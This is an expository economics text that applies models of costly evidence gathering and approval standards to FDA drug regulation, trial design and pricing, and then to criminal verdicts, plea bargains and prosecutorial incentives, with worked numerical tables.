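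In the running example, this reply applies only when κ is above 1.84. At κ = 0.5, McClellan's falling standard gives total welfare of about 0.37, compared with 0.25 under informer authority. At κ = 1, where informer authority does better than a fixed standard, the falling standard gives about 0.14, close to the planner's 0.145. Informer authority does better than the falling standard only once κ reaches roughly 1.5. The finding that informer authority is better at moderate research costs therefore depends on the evaluator being unable to adjust its standard.

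The falling standard leaves the company with no expected profit, so a company that could choose the arrangement would still choose informer authority.

The regulator could also subsidize the research. At κ = 1, a fixed approval standard of 60% and a subsidy covering about 44% of research costs would make the company give up at about 20%, as the planner would. Total welfare would then equal the planner's 0.145, if raising the money cost nothing. Without the subsidy, the company would expect to lose money by following the planner's two standards, so it would not follow them voluntarily.

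Artola Velasco and colleagues study a subsidy that the regulator pays only if the product is approved. In simulations based on data about antibiotics, their method raised social utility by more than 35% compared with standard single-stage trials. Some of that gain may come from the staged testing rather than the subsidy. Their measure of utility assigns the same benefit to every approved product, whether or not it works, and relies on a statistical test to limit false positives. It therefore can't show whether a subsidy strikes the right balance between approving bad drugs and losing good ones.

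## Applying the model to drug approval

When Henry and Ottaviani apply their model to medicines, the informer is the drug's sponsor, usually a pharmaceutical company. The evaluator is whoever decides whether patients get the drug, originally doctors and patients and now the FDA. The prior is what both sides believe when the sponsor asks to start testing on people, based on animal studies or human trials abroad.

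The cost ratio κ is harder to estimate, but trial costs give a rough range. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) cites estimates of $30 million to $150 million for a *pivotal* trial, the large kind on which an approval mainly rests. Suppose such a trial has a 90% chance of passing a drug that works and a 2.5% chance of passing one that does nothing. It then shifts the log-odds by about 5.25 on average, so each unit of log-odds costs between $6 million and $29 million. κ is therefore between 0.006 and 0.03 if approval is worth $1 billion to the company, and between 0.06 and 0.29 if it is worth $100 million.

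In the running example, informer authority does better than a fixed committed standard only when κ is above about 0.77. On these figures, κ for ordinary drugs is well below that. The estimate is crude, since it leaves out earlier research and the losses from delay, and the payoffs in the running example are invented. But anyone using the model to argue for weaker regulation would need to show that evidence is much more expensive than this, or that delay is very harmful.

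### Three periods of American regulation

Henry and Ottaviani match each of their arrangements to a period in US history. Informer authority corresponds to the years after 1905, when the American Medical Association's council checked what drugs contained, published a list of approved remedies, and kept advertisements for misbranded drugs out of the association's journal. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 introduced federal penalties for adulterating or misbranding medicines. These steps made companies' evidence easier to verify.

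The model fits this case only loosely because companies could sell a drug without the council's endorsement. Doctors and patients also made many separate decisions, which they could change later, while the model has one evaluator who decides once.

In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a toxic solvent, killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit safety data before selling a drug. Henry and Ottaviani match this law to the no-commitment case, but the FDA gained the power to ask for more evidence only gradually. In a 2014 draft of their paper, they wrote that the FDA at first had little power to demand further research and only 60 days to examine an application. The first years after 1938 therefore look more like informer authority, with the FDA in the place of the doctors.

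The third period began in 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of severe birth defects, mainly in Europe and Canada. Under the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, companies had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and the FDA could set standards for every stage of testing. Henry and Ottaviani's 2019 paper presents this as evaluator commitment.

This is the weakest of the three matches. The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, which isn't a numerical threshold, and Congress passed over stronger wording such as "preponderance of evidence". The 2014 draft instead describes the regulator under the same law as committing to a sequence of steps, not to an approval standard, and in it Henry and Ottaviani recommend moving towards standards. The history fits a general trend of growing FDA power, but we can't determine from it which arrangement produced which results.

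### How the price matters

So far the company's gain from approval has been a fixed number. For a drug, much of that gain comes from the price, which patients or their insurers pay. A higher price makes the company willing to gather evidence for longer before giving up, but it also means patients need stronger evidence that the drug is worth taking.

In the running example the price is 1, so a good drug is worth 5 to patients before they pay and a bad one does them 3 in harm. At a price of P, patients are indifferent about taking the drug when they believe it is good with probability (3 + P)/8. The price, like liability payments, doesn't change the planner's solution.

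Henry and Ottaviani prove (Proposition 6) that there is a threshold price at and above which informer authority gives higher welfare than evaluator commitment. For κ = 0.5 and a prior of 30%, total welfare per drug is:

| Price | Patients' myopic cutoff | Informer authority | Evaluator commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1.5 | 56% | 0.33 | 0.32 |
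| 2 | 62.5% | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The threshold here is just under 1.5. At a price of about 3, informer authority produces the planner's solution. Patients approve the drug when the probability that it is good reaches 75%, as the planner would, so the company also gives up where the planner would. Under commitment at the same price, patients have little left to gain from a good drug after paying for it, so they wait until the probability reaches about 91%, and the company quits if it falls to 19%.

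These results assume a price fixed before research begins. If the company instead sets the price when it applies for approval, it can charge patients the full benefit they expect from the drug. It then bears all the costs and receives all the benefits, so it makes the same choices as the planner under any of the arrangements. Patients get no net gain, but total welfare is as high as it can be.

If the evaluator sets the price at that point, the result is much worse. The company has already paid for its trials and would accept almost any offer. The company anticipates this, so it never starts the trials. Economists call this a *hold-up problem*.

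Henry and Ottaviani defend the fixed price by noting that US insurers negotiate most drug prices while the FDA handles approval. But some bargaining happens after the research. The Priority Review's *Aumseqa, Baxfendy, and Boehringer Ingelheim* (2026) lists a new federal rule on price negotiation by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The negotiated prices take effect in 2029. Companies that expect low negotiated prices have less reason to pay for trials. The effect is milder than in the model because Medicare is only one of many buyers.

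### When a planner should leave the decision to patients

The planner's cutoff is lower than the patients', and under informer authority this can put it at a disadvantage. In the running example with κ = 0.5, suppose the planner itself decides on a drug with a 30% prior. The company applies as soon as the belief reaches the planner's cutoff of 37.5%, and the planner can't credibly refuse. It therefore approves about 73 of every 100 such drugs, and 45 of those are bad.

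At a belief of 37.5%, approval is worth zero to society, so the research produces no benefit and total welfare is −0.12 per drug, the cost of the trials. If the planner instead lets patients decide, the company has to raise the belief to 50%, and total welfare is 0.25.

This is the first case of Henry and Ottaviani's Proposition 7. The second concerns drugs that the planner would approve without research. With a prior of 45%, immediate approval is worth 0.60. Patients would refuse the drug at that prior, so the company would run trials, and welfare would be about 0.78. In this case, delegation stops being worthwhile only when the price is close to 5, the full value of a good drug. Patients then want near certainty, so the company does too much research.

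Henry and Ottaviani suggest that this explains why the government left drug evaluation to the medical profession before 1938. The arrangement may have been sensible, but they don't show that anyone chose it for this reason. The government had few alternatives because it had little power over drug companies.

Delegating the decision helps only when the planner cannot commit to a standard. For the drug with a 30% prior, a planner who could commit would set the standard at about 59% and get total welfare of 0.31. Such a planner would keep the decision, which fits the FDA's larger role after 1962.

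### Standards high enough to block trials

An evaluator who cares only about patients never wants to prevent research, since someone else pays for it, but a planner who counts its cost sometimes does. Henry and Ottaviani's Proposition 8 describes the standard such a planner would commit to.

The problem arises with unpromising drugs that would be very profitable if approved. Suppose the price is 4 and κ = 0.5. Without commitment, the planner would approve at about 75%, and the company would test any drug with a prior above 9.3%. The planner would abandon a drug at 12.1%. For a drug with an 11% prior, the company expects a profit of about 0.009 from running trials, while society as a whole expects to lose 0.017. If the planner commits to a standard above 82%, the company doesn't start trials. Henry and Ottaviani call this a *blocking* commitment.

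For a more promising drug, the planner wants some research but less than the company would do. With a 30% prior and the same price, the planner would commit to an approval standard of about 79% to make the company quit earlier. If the price were below about 3, the company would do too little research instead, and the planner would commit to a lower standard than it would use if it couldn't commit.

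Trials also draw on a limited supply of patients. Henry and Ottaviani cite a 2017 *New York Times* report that about 1,000 trials of cancer immunotherapies were under way, so many that it was hard to find enough patients. When a patient joins one company's trial, another trial loses a possible participant, and the first company doesn't bear that loss.

Companies need the FDA's clearance before testing a drug on people in the United States, and the FDA can put the application on *clinical hold*. Henry and Ottaviani offer this as a real example of blocking. According to the figures they cite, the FDA received 1,410 applications in 2013, put 8.9% of them on hold, and later authorized about half of the ones it had held.

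The figures show that the FDA can stop trials before they start, but not that it does so for the same reason as the planner in the model. The planner blocks a trial because the drug is unlikely to work and the evidence isn't worth its cost. The most common grounds for the FDA's holds were manufacturing problems, followed by clinical and toxicology concerns. These problems mostly concern whether a trial is safe to run, and companies can often fix them. Recent policy also favours starting trials over blocking them. In September 2026, the agency began a pilot programme to bring new medicines into human testing faster, as Wu (2026) reports in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*.

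### How trials limit the sponsor's freedom to stop

Real sponsors have much less freedom to stop than the company in the model. As the FDA explains in its draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a conventional trial fixes two numbers in advance. One is the chance that a useless drug passes, usually 2.5%. The other is the trial's *power*, the chance that it detects a real effect of a given size, usually 80% or 90%. These two numbers and the expected effect largely determine how many patients the sponsor must enrol.

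Many trials include *interim analyses*, planned looks at the data before the trial ends. If a company tested for success at the 2.5% level at five evenly spaced looks, a useless drug would have about a 7% chance of passing at least once. The FDA therefore wants the company to specify success criteria for each look beforehand. In conventional trials, these criteria must keep the overall chance that a useless drug passes at 2.5%. One common method requires a level of about 0.8% at each of five looks. The standard rules on optional stopping thus reflect Armitage's concern about error rates more than Savage's view that the posterior is enough.

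The sponsor often doesn't know how its own trial is going. In many large trials, an independent monitoring board reviews the interim results in confidence and recommends whether to continue. The FDA writes in another draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), that keeping interim results confidential affects how strong the final evidence is.

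These practices mostly restrict stopping for success. A company can still give up whenever it likes, although it has little information to guide that decision during a blinded trial. In practice, the best time to apply something like a rejection standard is between trials. According to The Priority Review, among industry trials that stopped early for a stated reason, the reason is now a sponsor or business decision in six out of ten, up from three out of ten. That fits the assumption that sponsors choose when to quit, but a business decision could also result from a merger or a shortage of money.

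A fixed design also requires more evidence on average than a sequential one. The trial described at the start of this section collects 5.25 units of evidence, whatever the results. With a 30% prior, Wald's continuous test would achieve the same two error rates with about 2.4 units on average. Interim analyses reduce this difference. Some of the extra data also helps regulators learn about side effects and how different groups of patients respond, which the model leaves out.

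### One pivotal trial or two

For decades, the FDA generally expected two successful pivotal trials. The law did not strictly require two, according to Berry Consultants' *The Rumored Shift to a One Trial Standard for FDA Substantial Evidence*. Since 1997, the law has let the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, and most cancer drugs already won approval that way. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary, then senior FDA officials, announced that one trial would become the default. The change most affects drugs for common diseases, according to AJMC, a medical news outlet.

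Prasad and Makary put the chance that a useless drug passes at 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two. They argue that the second trial's added protection matters less now that companies know more about how their drugs work before testing them. In the model's terms, they argue that the prior probability that a drug works has risen.

These rules imply an approval standard for the FDA, though Henry and Ottaviani don't estimate one from data. The next table gives the chance that a drug works, first for the average drug that passes and then for one that only just passes. The figures assume that a drug either does nothing or has exactly the effect the trial is designed to find, and that each trial has 90% power.

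| Prior | One trial, average pass | One trial, narrow pass | Two trials, average pass | Two trials, both narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 25% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 30% | 94% | 56% | 99.8% | 79% |
| 50% | 97% | 75% | 99.9% | 90% |

The narrow passes are the closest equivalent to S, since they are the weakest results the test accepts, but they vary a great deal with the prior. This is because a significance test sets a standard for the new evidence, while the model's evaluator sets one for the belief. If the FDA used only a 2.5% test, it would approve some drugs with a 25% chance of working and refuse others with a better chance.

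The June 2026 guidance moves partly towards a standard for beliefs. The FDA writes that the right significance level depends on the prior probability that the drug works, and that 2.5% may be too lenient for a single trial when this probability is low. For example, if drugs with a 10% prior are to be as likely to work after passing as drugs with a 30% prior tested at 2.5%, their level has to fall to about 0.65%. The FDA may also accept a weaker result than 2.5% when other evidence is strong, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

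The evaluator's best commitment follows a similar pattern. In the running example, approval requires evidence that raises the log-odds by about 1.6 for a drug with a 20% prior and by 1.1 for one with a 50% prior.

What replaces the second trial matters a lot. Learning that a drug has passed a second trial multiplies the odds that it works by 36 (90% divided by 2.5%). Arnold & Porter read the guidance as asking for confirmatory evidence that can substitute for that trial. Trials of closely related drugs might be strong enough evidence, but laboratory work on how a drug acts probably isn't.

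Another option is a single trial with a much stricter test. Two statisticians at Berry Consultants prefer one trial at a significance level of 0.0625%, which is 2.5% of 2.5%, to two trials at 2.5%. By the standard sample-size formula, the single trial needs about a fifth fewer patients for the same error rates. But a flaw in the design of one large trial affects all of the evidence, whereas a second trial run differently might reveal it.

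Prasad and Makary expect a surge in drug development, and Henry and Ottaviani's model also predicts one when the standard becomes easier to meet. But the table shows that if many of the new projects have low priors, approved drugs will become less reliable, even though each one has passed the same test.

### Bayesian trials

The FDA's January 2026 guidance covers trials whose main analysis uses Bayes' rule, and some of these come much closer to the model. The FDA describes three ways to define success. One is to choose a threshold that keeps the usual 2.5% error rate, in which case the Bayesian calculation changes little about the standard. Another is to require a high enough posterior probability that the drug works, which is an approval standard in the model's sense. With a threshold of 98%, for instance, a drug that only just passes has a 2% chance of being ineffective.

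The third way is to weigh the harm from approving an ineffective drug against the harm from refusing an effective one, and pick the rule with the lowest expected loss. The evaluator's myopic cutoff is set this way. The model also includes the company's response, which such a calculation leaves out by default.

The FDA has already accepted some evidence of this type. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment to prevent repeated *C. difficile* infections, after a trial whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial. The model assumes that the sponsor and the agency share a prior, but in practice the sponsor has to justify its prior and agree it with the agency before the trial. Ji (2026) stresses in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that sponsors also need to work out in advance how the design would perform, often by simulation.

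### How firmly the FDA can commit

Sponsors are supposed to discuss their plans with the FDA before a pivotal trial, which gives them some idea of the standard they will face. But both of the 2026 guidances are drafts, and neither binds the agency. Prasad and Makary kept the right to demand a second trial if a drug's mechanism is unclear, if the outcome is short-term, or if the first trial has a weakness. BioSpace reports in *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* that companies want to know where the agency will use this discretion.

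Current practice therefore falls between evaluator commitment and no commitment. The FDA announces a standard, but it can still ask for more evidence after the company has paid for the research.

McClellan argued that the FDA would keep its promises because it deals with the same companies repeatedly. That is less convincing when the agency's leadership changes often. Prasad and Makary had both left their posts by the time the June guidance came out. Gardner (2026) reported on 1 December 2026, in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. Career staff and written rules provide some continuity, but a company that starts a five-year programme today can't be sure who will judge it.

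In the model, weak commitment is most harmful when evidence is expensive relative to the value of approval. In the earlier example without commitment, the company tested a drug with a 30% prior at κ = 0.1 but not at κ = 0.5. Drugs for rare diseases are more likely to have a high cost ratio, because they have few buyers and trial patients are hard to find. The FDA introduced a new framework for reviewing these drugs in October 2026. One analyst quoted in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) thought it might make approval less of a "guessing game" for investors.

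## Applying the model to criminal evidence and verdicts

The evaluator in the drug model can only approve or reject, but a court also decides how long a convicted defendant goes to prison. Siegel and Strulovici argue that the sentence should depend on the strength of the evidence. They propose a third verdict, with a shorter sentence than other convicted defendants get, for people whom a court would convict today but whose guilt remains in some doubt.

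Several legal scholars had already argued for sentences of this kind. One of them, Lando, worried that such sentences might change how hard lawyers search for evidence. If a doubtful case can end in a compromise, there may be less reason to resolve the doubt. Siegel and Strulovici use a stopping model to find out whether this happens.

### Two verdicts and three

In their example, the right sentence is 1 for a guilty defendant and 0 for an innocent one. Society's loss is the square of the distance from the right sentence. Letting a guilty defendant go free therefore costs 1, sentencing him to 2/3 costs 1/9, and sentencing an innocent person to 2/3 costs 4/9. If q is the probability of guilt, a sentence of s gives an expected welfare of

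−q(1 − s)² − (1 − q)s².

The court's verdict depends only on its final belief. Under each verdict, welfare is a straight line in q:

| Probability of guilt | Sentence, two verdicts | Welfare | Sentence, three verdicts | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | 0 | −q | 0 | −q |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/3 | q/3 − 4/9 | 1/3 | −1/9 − q/3 |
| Above 1/2 | 2/3 | q/3 − 4/9 | 2/3 | q/3 − 4/9 |

With two verdicts, welfare has a kink but no jump at the court's myopic cutoff of 1/3. Adding a third verdict makes it jump from −1/3 to −2/9 at that belief, because the shorter sentence is clearly better than acquittal there.

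The jump occurs because Siegel and Strulovici keep the old threshold of 1/3, although the planner would prefer a sentence of 1/3 to an acquittal at any belief above 1/6. They keep it so that the reform convicts nobody whom the court would acquit today.

They start with a planner who can buy one more piece of evidence. Suppose it will raise or lower the belief by 10 percentage points, with equal chances. The value of the evidence, before subtracting its cost, is the average welfare after seeing it minus the welfare from deciding now:

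| Belief now | Value with two verdicts | Value with three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.044 | 0.078 |
| 38% | 0.036 | −0.038 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.033 |

The third verdict makes evidence more valuable at beliefs of 30% and 50%, but at 38% the planner would rather not see it. If the belief fell to 28%, the court would have to acquit, even though a short sentence would give higher welfare. Siegel and Strulovici call the region where the planner prefers not to see evidence the "doughnut hole".

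### Correcting the continuous version

In the main version of the trial model, evidence arrives continuously, as in the drug model. The planner pays c per unit of time and discounts the future at rate r. Two details of the appendix need correcting.

The solution printed there is built from terms such as q^(−1/2)(1 − q)^(3/2). These solve the planner's equation when D²/r = 8/3, where D measures the quality of the evidence, but Siegel and Strulovici give the ratio as 3/2. The error probably dates from an earlier version of the paper, *Improving Criminal Trials by Reflecting Residual Doubt* (2016), in which the equation lacks a factor of ½ and the ratio appears as 3/4 instead of 4/3. They seem to have inverted the fraction, then doubled it when they added the missing factor. The error changes only which discount rate the formula applies to. In the notation used for drugs, the correct rate is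 three-quarters of the speed of learning, μ′.

Discounting itself is a bigger problem. Siegel and Strulovici include it to reflect the burden of long proceedings on everyone involved. But welfare in their example is never positive, so the planner benefits from delaying a verdict. An open case counts as zero, the same as a perfect outcome. With r = 1 and c = 0.1, investigating forever gives discounted welfare of −0.1. Convicting a defendant who is certainly guilty gives −1/9, because the sentence of 2/3 is shorter than it should be. The planner would therefore never convict anyone. If evidence were free, the planner would never reach a verdict in any case with any doubt.

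Without discounting, this problem disappears, and the method for Wald's problem applies. If the cost ratio κ is 0.2, evidence that moves the log-odds by 1 on average costs a fifth as much as letting a guilty defendant go. The planner gathers evidence at the following beliefs:

| κ | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% to 83% | 7% to 83% |
| 0.1 | 13% to 67% | 12% to 69%, but stops if the belief reaches 33% |
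| 0.2 | 20% to 51% | 16% to 33%, and 40% to 60% |
| 0.4 | 26% to 42% | 20% to 33%, and 45% to 55% |

Siegel and Strulovici's main conclusions still hold. When the cost of evidence, κ, is below about 0.08, the third verdict makes no difference to an investigation, because the planner continues until it is confident enough to acquit or to give the full sentence. At higher costs, the third verdict makes evidence worth gathering at more extreme beliefs in both directions. Once κ exceeds about 0.115, evidence is also no longer worth gathering at beliefs just above 1/3.

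### Why the gap opens

When κ = 0.2 and the belief is 35%, a planner with two verdicts has an expected loss of 0.35 from acquittal and 0.33 from conviction. Both losses are high, so the planner gathers more evidence before choosing. With three verdicts, a sentence of 1/3 has an expected loss of only 0.23. The planner stops immediately because more evidence could lead to an acquittal it would regret and, with the belief so far from 1/2, is unlikely to lead to the longer sentence.

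When the belief is just below 1/3, the planner has a strong reason to keep gathering evidence, because a small rise in the belief gains it 1/9. The planner therefore faces the same problem as the informer in the drug model, with 1/9 as the gain from approval and 1/3 as the approval standard. The same equation gives the lower limit of 16%.

Smooth pasting fails at 1/3 because the law fixes this stopping point. At κ = 0.2, the planner's value has a slope of about +0.10 just below 1/3 and −0.33 just above it. At the limits the planner chooses, such as 16% and 60%, the slopes on either side match.

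The sentence of 1/3 is a little too short for the middle group. With these losses, the best sentence for a group equals the share of its members who are guilty. Each defendant in the middle group has a probability of guilt between 1/3 and 1/2, so unless they are all at exactly 1/3, more than a third of them are guilty. A sentence of about 0.4 would be better. Welfare would still jump at 1/3, so the pattern would be similar.

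Lando's worry becomes more serious if the court can use many verdicts. Suppose every convicted defendant gets a sentence equal to the probability of guilt, up to a maximum of 2/3. At κ = 0.2, the planner gathers evidence only while the probability of guilt is between 16% and 33%. Above that range, new evidence would change the sentence too little to justify gathering it. Campbell and Zhang found the same effect for a decision maker who reports a probability. Siegel and Strulovici prove that adding another verdict can always raise welfare when the evidence is fixed, but a planner with many verdicts may gather less evidence.

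### Is it legitimate to sentence by probability?

A common objection is that the state shouldn't imprison people whose guilt it admits is doubtful. Even Fisher, a legal scholar who supports such sentencing, calls this a strong case against it.

Siegel and Strulovici propose a reform that makes no defendant worse off (Proposition 1). They start from the best two-verdict system and keep its conviction threshold. That system's single sentence for everyone convicted is a compromise between punishing the guilty too little and punishing the innocent at all. A larger share of defendants convicted on weaker evidence are innocent, so giving that group a slightly shorter sentence raises welfare. No defendant faces a longer sentence or a higher chance of conviction. The result also holds when the law aims to deter crime, and it requires few assumptions about how the court weighs evidence, but it can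 fail if the original sentence was much too lenient.

But this guarantee assumes that the third verdict doesn't change the evidence, and their own stopping model shows that it does. Consider 100 suspects who each have a 30% probability of guilt, with κ = 0.2:

| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 32 | 81 |
| Innocent people convicted | 16 | 54 |
| Average sentence of a guilty suspect | 0.36 | 0.30 |
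| Average sentence of an innocent suspect | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Welfare per suspect, including the cost of evidence | −0.27 | −0.22 |

With two verdicts, the planner convicts only once its belief in guilt reaches 51%, because at the legal threshold conviction is no better than acquittal. With three verdicts, it convicts at 33%. Welfare rises because sentences are shorter and the planner spends less on evidence. But more than three times as many innocent people go to prison, and the average punishment of an innocent suspect, counting acquittals as zero, rises by about 70%.

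With three verdicts, the planner also investigates some suspects it would release immediately with two. For example, a suspect with an 18% probability of guilt is no longer released immediately and has about a 12% chance of conviction.

The size of these effects depends on the example's low threshold of 1/3, but the reasoning applies at higher thresholds too. If the milder verdict is clearly better than acquittal at the threshold, an investigator who cares only about the case at hand has a reason to stop gathering evidence there.

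Legislators might also want to lower the threshold. In the 2016 version, Siegel and Strulovici show that the best unrestricted three-verdict system convicts at least as many people as the best two-verdict system, and usually more (Proposition 4). It also gives longer sentences when the evidence is strongest. The reform's safeguards therefore depend on legislators giving up some of the gains that the theory predicts.

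### Splitting acquittals

Siegel and Strulovici also consider dividing acquittals into "not guilty" and "not proven", as Scottish law did. Neither verdict leads to prison, so the division gives the state no new power to punish. It does change the stigma, which in their model falls on anyone whose verdict implies a high enough probability of guilt.

If every acquitted defendant would otherwise carry a stigma, splitting acquittals by adding a "not proven" verdict can clear those with the weakest evidence against them. This raises welfare if their odds of guilt are below d_i/d_g, where d_i is the harm from stigmatising an innocent person and d_g is the benefit from stigmatising a guilty one. If acquittal normally clears a defendant's name, the split can only add a stigma for the "not proven" group, which helps only if the most suspicious acquitted defendants have odds of guilt above that ratio.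 Splitting acquittals therefore doesn't always help, whereas splitting convictions always can if the evidence stays the same.

### A calculation: the prosecutor who wants long sentences

The following calculation, which isn't in Siegel and Strulovici's papers, replaces their unbiased planner with a prosecutor who wants the longest possible sentence, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Evidence is free and public, nobody discounts the future, and the prosecutor decides when to stop. This is the static prosecutor's problem with sentences in place of convictions, so the concave envelope gives the solution.

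With two verdicts, the prosecutor stops as soon as the belief reaches 1/3 and the court imposes 2/3. With three verdicts, stopping at 1/3 yields a sentence of only 1/3. If the prosecutor continues instead, the belief has a 2/3 chance of reaching 1/2 before it falls to zero. The expected sentence is then 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, which is longer, so the prosecutor continues. For 100 defendants with a 30% prior:

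| | Two verdicts | Three verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor stops at | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Convicted | 90 | 60 |
| Innocent people convicted | 60 | 30 |
| Average sentence per defendant | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Welfare per defendant | −0.30 | −0.17 |

The court never uses the third verdict, but having it available halves the number of innocent people convicted because it makes a weak case less rewarding for the prosecutor.

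This benefit is easily lost. If the middle sentence is longer than about 0.41, and the belief needed for the full sentence rises to match, the prosecutor does better to settle at 1/3, like the chair in Brocas and Carrillo's hiring committee. The prosecutor would then still convict 90 defendants, though on the shorter sentence. A middle sentence better suited to the defendants who receive it could be that long. The effect of a third verdict on wrongful convictions therefore depends on who runs the investigation as well as on the sentences.

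### How jurors might react

Jurors might convict more readily if they know that a doubtful conviction brings a short sentence. To prevent this, Siegel and Strulovici suggest that the jury still decide between "guilty" and "not guilty" under the current instructions. The remaining doubt would then affect the sentence through a judge, a guideline or a second jury decision.

This works only if jurors ignore what happens at sentencing. Siegel and Strulovici point out that American courts usually keep the punishment from the jury. The Capital Jury Project, a survey of former death-penalty jurors, found that most greatly underestimated how long a convicted defendant would spend in prison. A study of violent crime in North Carolina also found that defendants who faced longer sentences were more likely to be convicted at trial. This correlation across cases doesn't show how the same jury would react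 to a different sentence.

Other evidence in their paper suggests that jurors look for compromises. In *State v. May*, an Arizona case from 2007, the jury twice failed to reach a verdict in a child molestation trial, then convicted the defendant on five counts and acquitted him on two. He was sentenced to 75 years. One legal scholar thought it likely that he had molested either all of the children or none, and concluded that the jurors had compromised. Siegel and Strulovici see the case as a reason to let sentences reflect doubt openly. But jurors who already compromise informally might also respond to a new, formal way of doing so, especially if the reform is well known.

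### Plea bargains bring back two verdicts

According to the 2016 version of the paper, more than 90% of American criminal cases end in plea bargains, in which the defendant admits guilt in return for a lower sentence. In *Judicial Mechanism Design* (2021), Siegel and Strulovici ask what system a planner would design if defendants know whether they are guilty and can say so before the trial. The planner would offer a plea bargain and try anyone who refuses it. The court would then either acquit or give the longest sentence the law allows.

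An example shows why. Suppose a trial produces strong evidence against 60% of guilty defendants and 5% of innocent ones, and moderate evidence against 30% and 25%. Defendants care only about their average sentence. The court could respond to the evidence in two ways:

| | Guilty defendant expects | Innocent defendant expects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years on strong evidence, 4 on moderate | 7.2 years | 1.5 years |
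| 12 years on strong evidence, otherwise acquittal | 7.2 years | 0.6 years |

The court can then offer 7.2 years to anyone who pleads guilty. Guilty defendants gain nothing by going to trial, while innocent ones prefer it. The court punishes only on the strongest evidence, which rarely arises against innocent people, so it protects them without making a trial more attractive to the guilty.

In the 2020 version of *Judicial Mechanism Design*, Siegel and Strulovici write that, without plea bargains, more than two verdicts would be best. Their case for a third verdict is therefore strongest where courts rarely use plea bargains. They note that many countries use plea bargains much less than the United States does, especially for serious crimes.

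If every guilty defendant accepts the plea offer, everyone who goes to trial is innocent, but the court still has to convict some of them because otherwise guilty defendants would stop pleading guilty. In the 2020 version, Siegel and Strulovici soften this uncomfortable result by letting a small share of guilty defendants go to trial. This reduces welfare only slightly and allows the evidence to help identify who is guilty.

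Innocent people may also accept a plea if they fear trial more than guilty people do. According to the 2016 version, a three-verdict system can do better than a two-verdict system with a plea if the sentence after a trial is too harsh.

The theorem also assumes that changing the sentences doesn't change the evidence, as long as defendants still have a reason to tell the truth. The stopping model drops this assumption, and none of these papers shows that two verdicts with a plea remain best when investigators adjust their effort to the sentences.

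### Deterrence and dropping cases early

The planner in the stopping model only looks forward, because the crime has already happened. Siegel and Strulovici defend this by arguing that investigators mostly care about the facts of their case. But people deciding whether to commit a crime also consider how investigators will treat them.

The planner overlooks how the third verdict affects the incentive to obey the law. In the earlier table for suspects at 30%, the third verdict lowers a guilty suspect's average sentence from 0.36 to 0.30 and raises an innocent suspect's from 0.15 to 0.26. The difference shrinks from 0.21 to 0.04, so someone who expects to become a suspect whether or not they break the law has much less reason to obey it. At 18%, however, a guilty suspect's average sentence rises from zero to about 0.07.

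Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, includes these effects in the decision to continue or drop a case. In his model, some people can commit harmful acts, and others can do harmless things that look similar, such as cutting prices in a way that resembles an attempt to ruin a competitor. Continuing a case costs money. It also makes people expect more punishment, which deters harmful acts but also discourages harmless ones, an effect he calls *chilling*.

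This makes the decision to continue quite different from Wald's problem:

- A single cutoff for the strength of the evidence isn't enough (Proposition 4). It can be best to drop a fairly strong case that would be expensive to pursue and to continue a weaker one that would be cheap.
- Higher costs for the defendant can favour continuing, because the prospect of those costs also deters people.
- If legal proceedings are expensive on average, deterrence is worth more, since every act it prevents also saves the cost of a case.

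The final stage has no further costs, and the best rule is again a cutoff for the strength of the evidence (Proposition 6). The cutoff depends on how many harmful and harmless acts are close to being deterred, rather than on the probability that this defendant is guilty. Kaplow also questions the common view that courts should become stricter as a case moves forward. By the later stages, much of the money has already been spent, which is a reason to be more willing to continue.

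He notes that the ordinary value-of-information problem suits decisions that mainly regulate future conduct, such as drug authorisation. His objection is therefore stronger against the criminal application than against Henry and Ottaviani's main one.

### Police effort and charging standards

In practice, the police gather much of the evidence and prosecutors decide whether it is good enough to bring charges. *Coordinated Justice* (Clark, 2026) models them as separate players. An elected prosecutor announces a strict or lenient charging standard, and the police then decide how much effort to put into each case and which crimes to focus on.

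Under a strict standard, the prosecutor charges only if the police deliver a strong file, so police effort raises the chances of both a charge and a conviction. If the prosecutor charges everyone, effort raises only the chance of conviction, so the police do less. A stricter standard therefore makes the police work harder, whereas in the drug model it makes the company give up sooner. But a strict standard also leads police to shift towards types of crime where strong evidence is easier to produce, which is similar to the effect in the drug model.

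A lenient standard lets the prosecutor charge weak cases but doesn't require it, so there can be two stable outcomes. Suppose half of all cases are good enough to win in court, and the prosecutor will charge any case with at least a 30% chance of being one of them.

| | Low police effort | High police effort |
|---|---|---|
| Winnable cases that produce a strong file | 30% | 90% |
| Other cases that produce a strong file | 10% | 20% |
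| Chance that a weak file is winnable | 44% | 11% |
| Prosecutor's response to weak files | Charges | Declines |

When the police do little work, the prosecutor can't infer much from a weak file and charges anyway, so the police have little reason to work harder. When they work thoroughly, a weak file counts against the case, so the prosecutor declines it and the police have to stay thorough to get charges.

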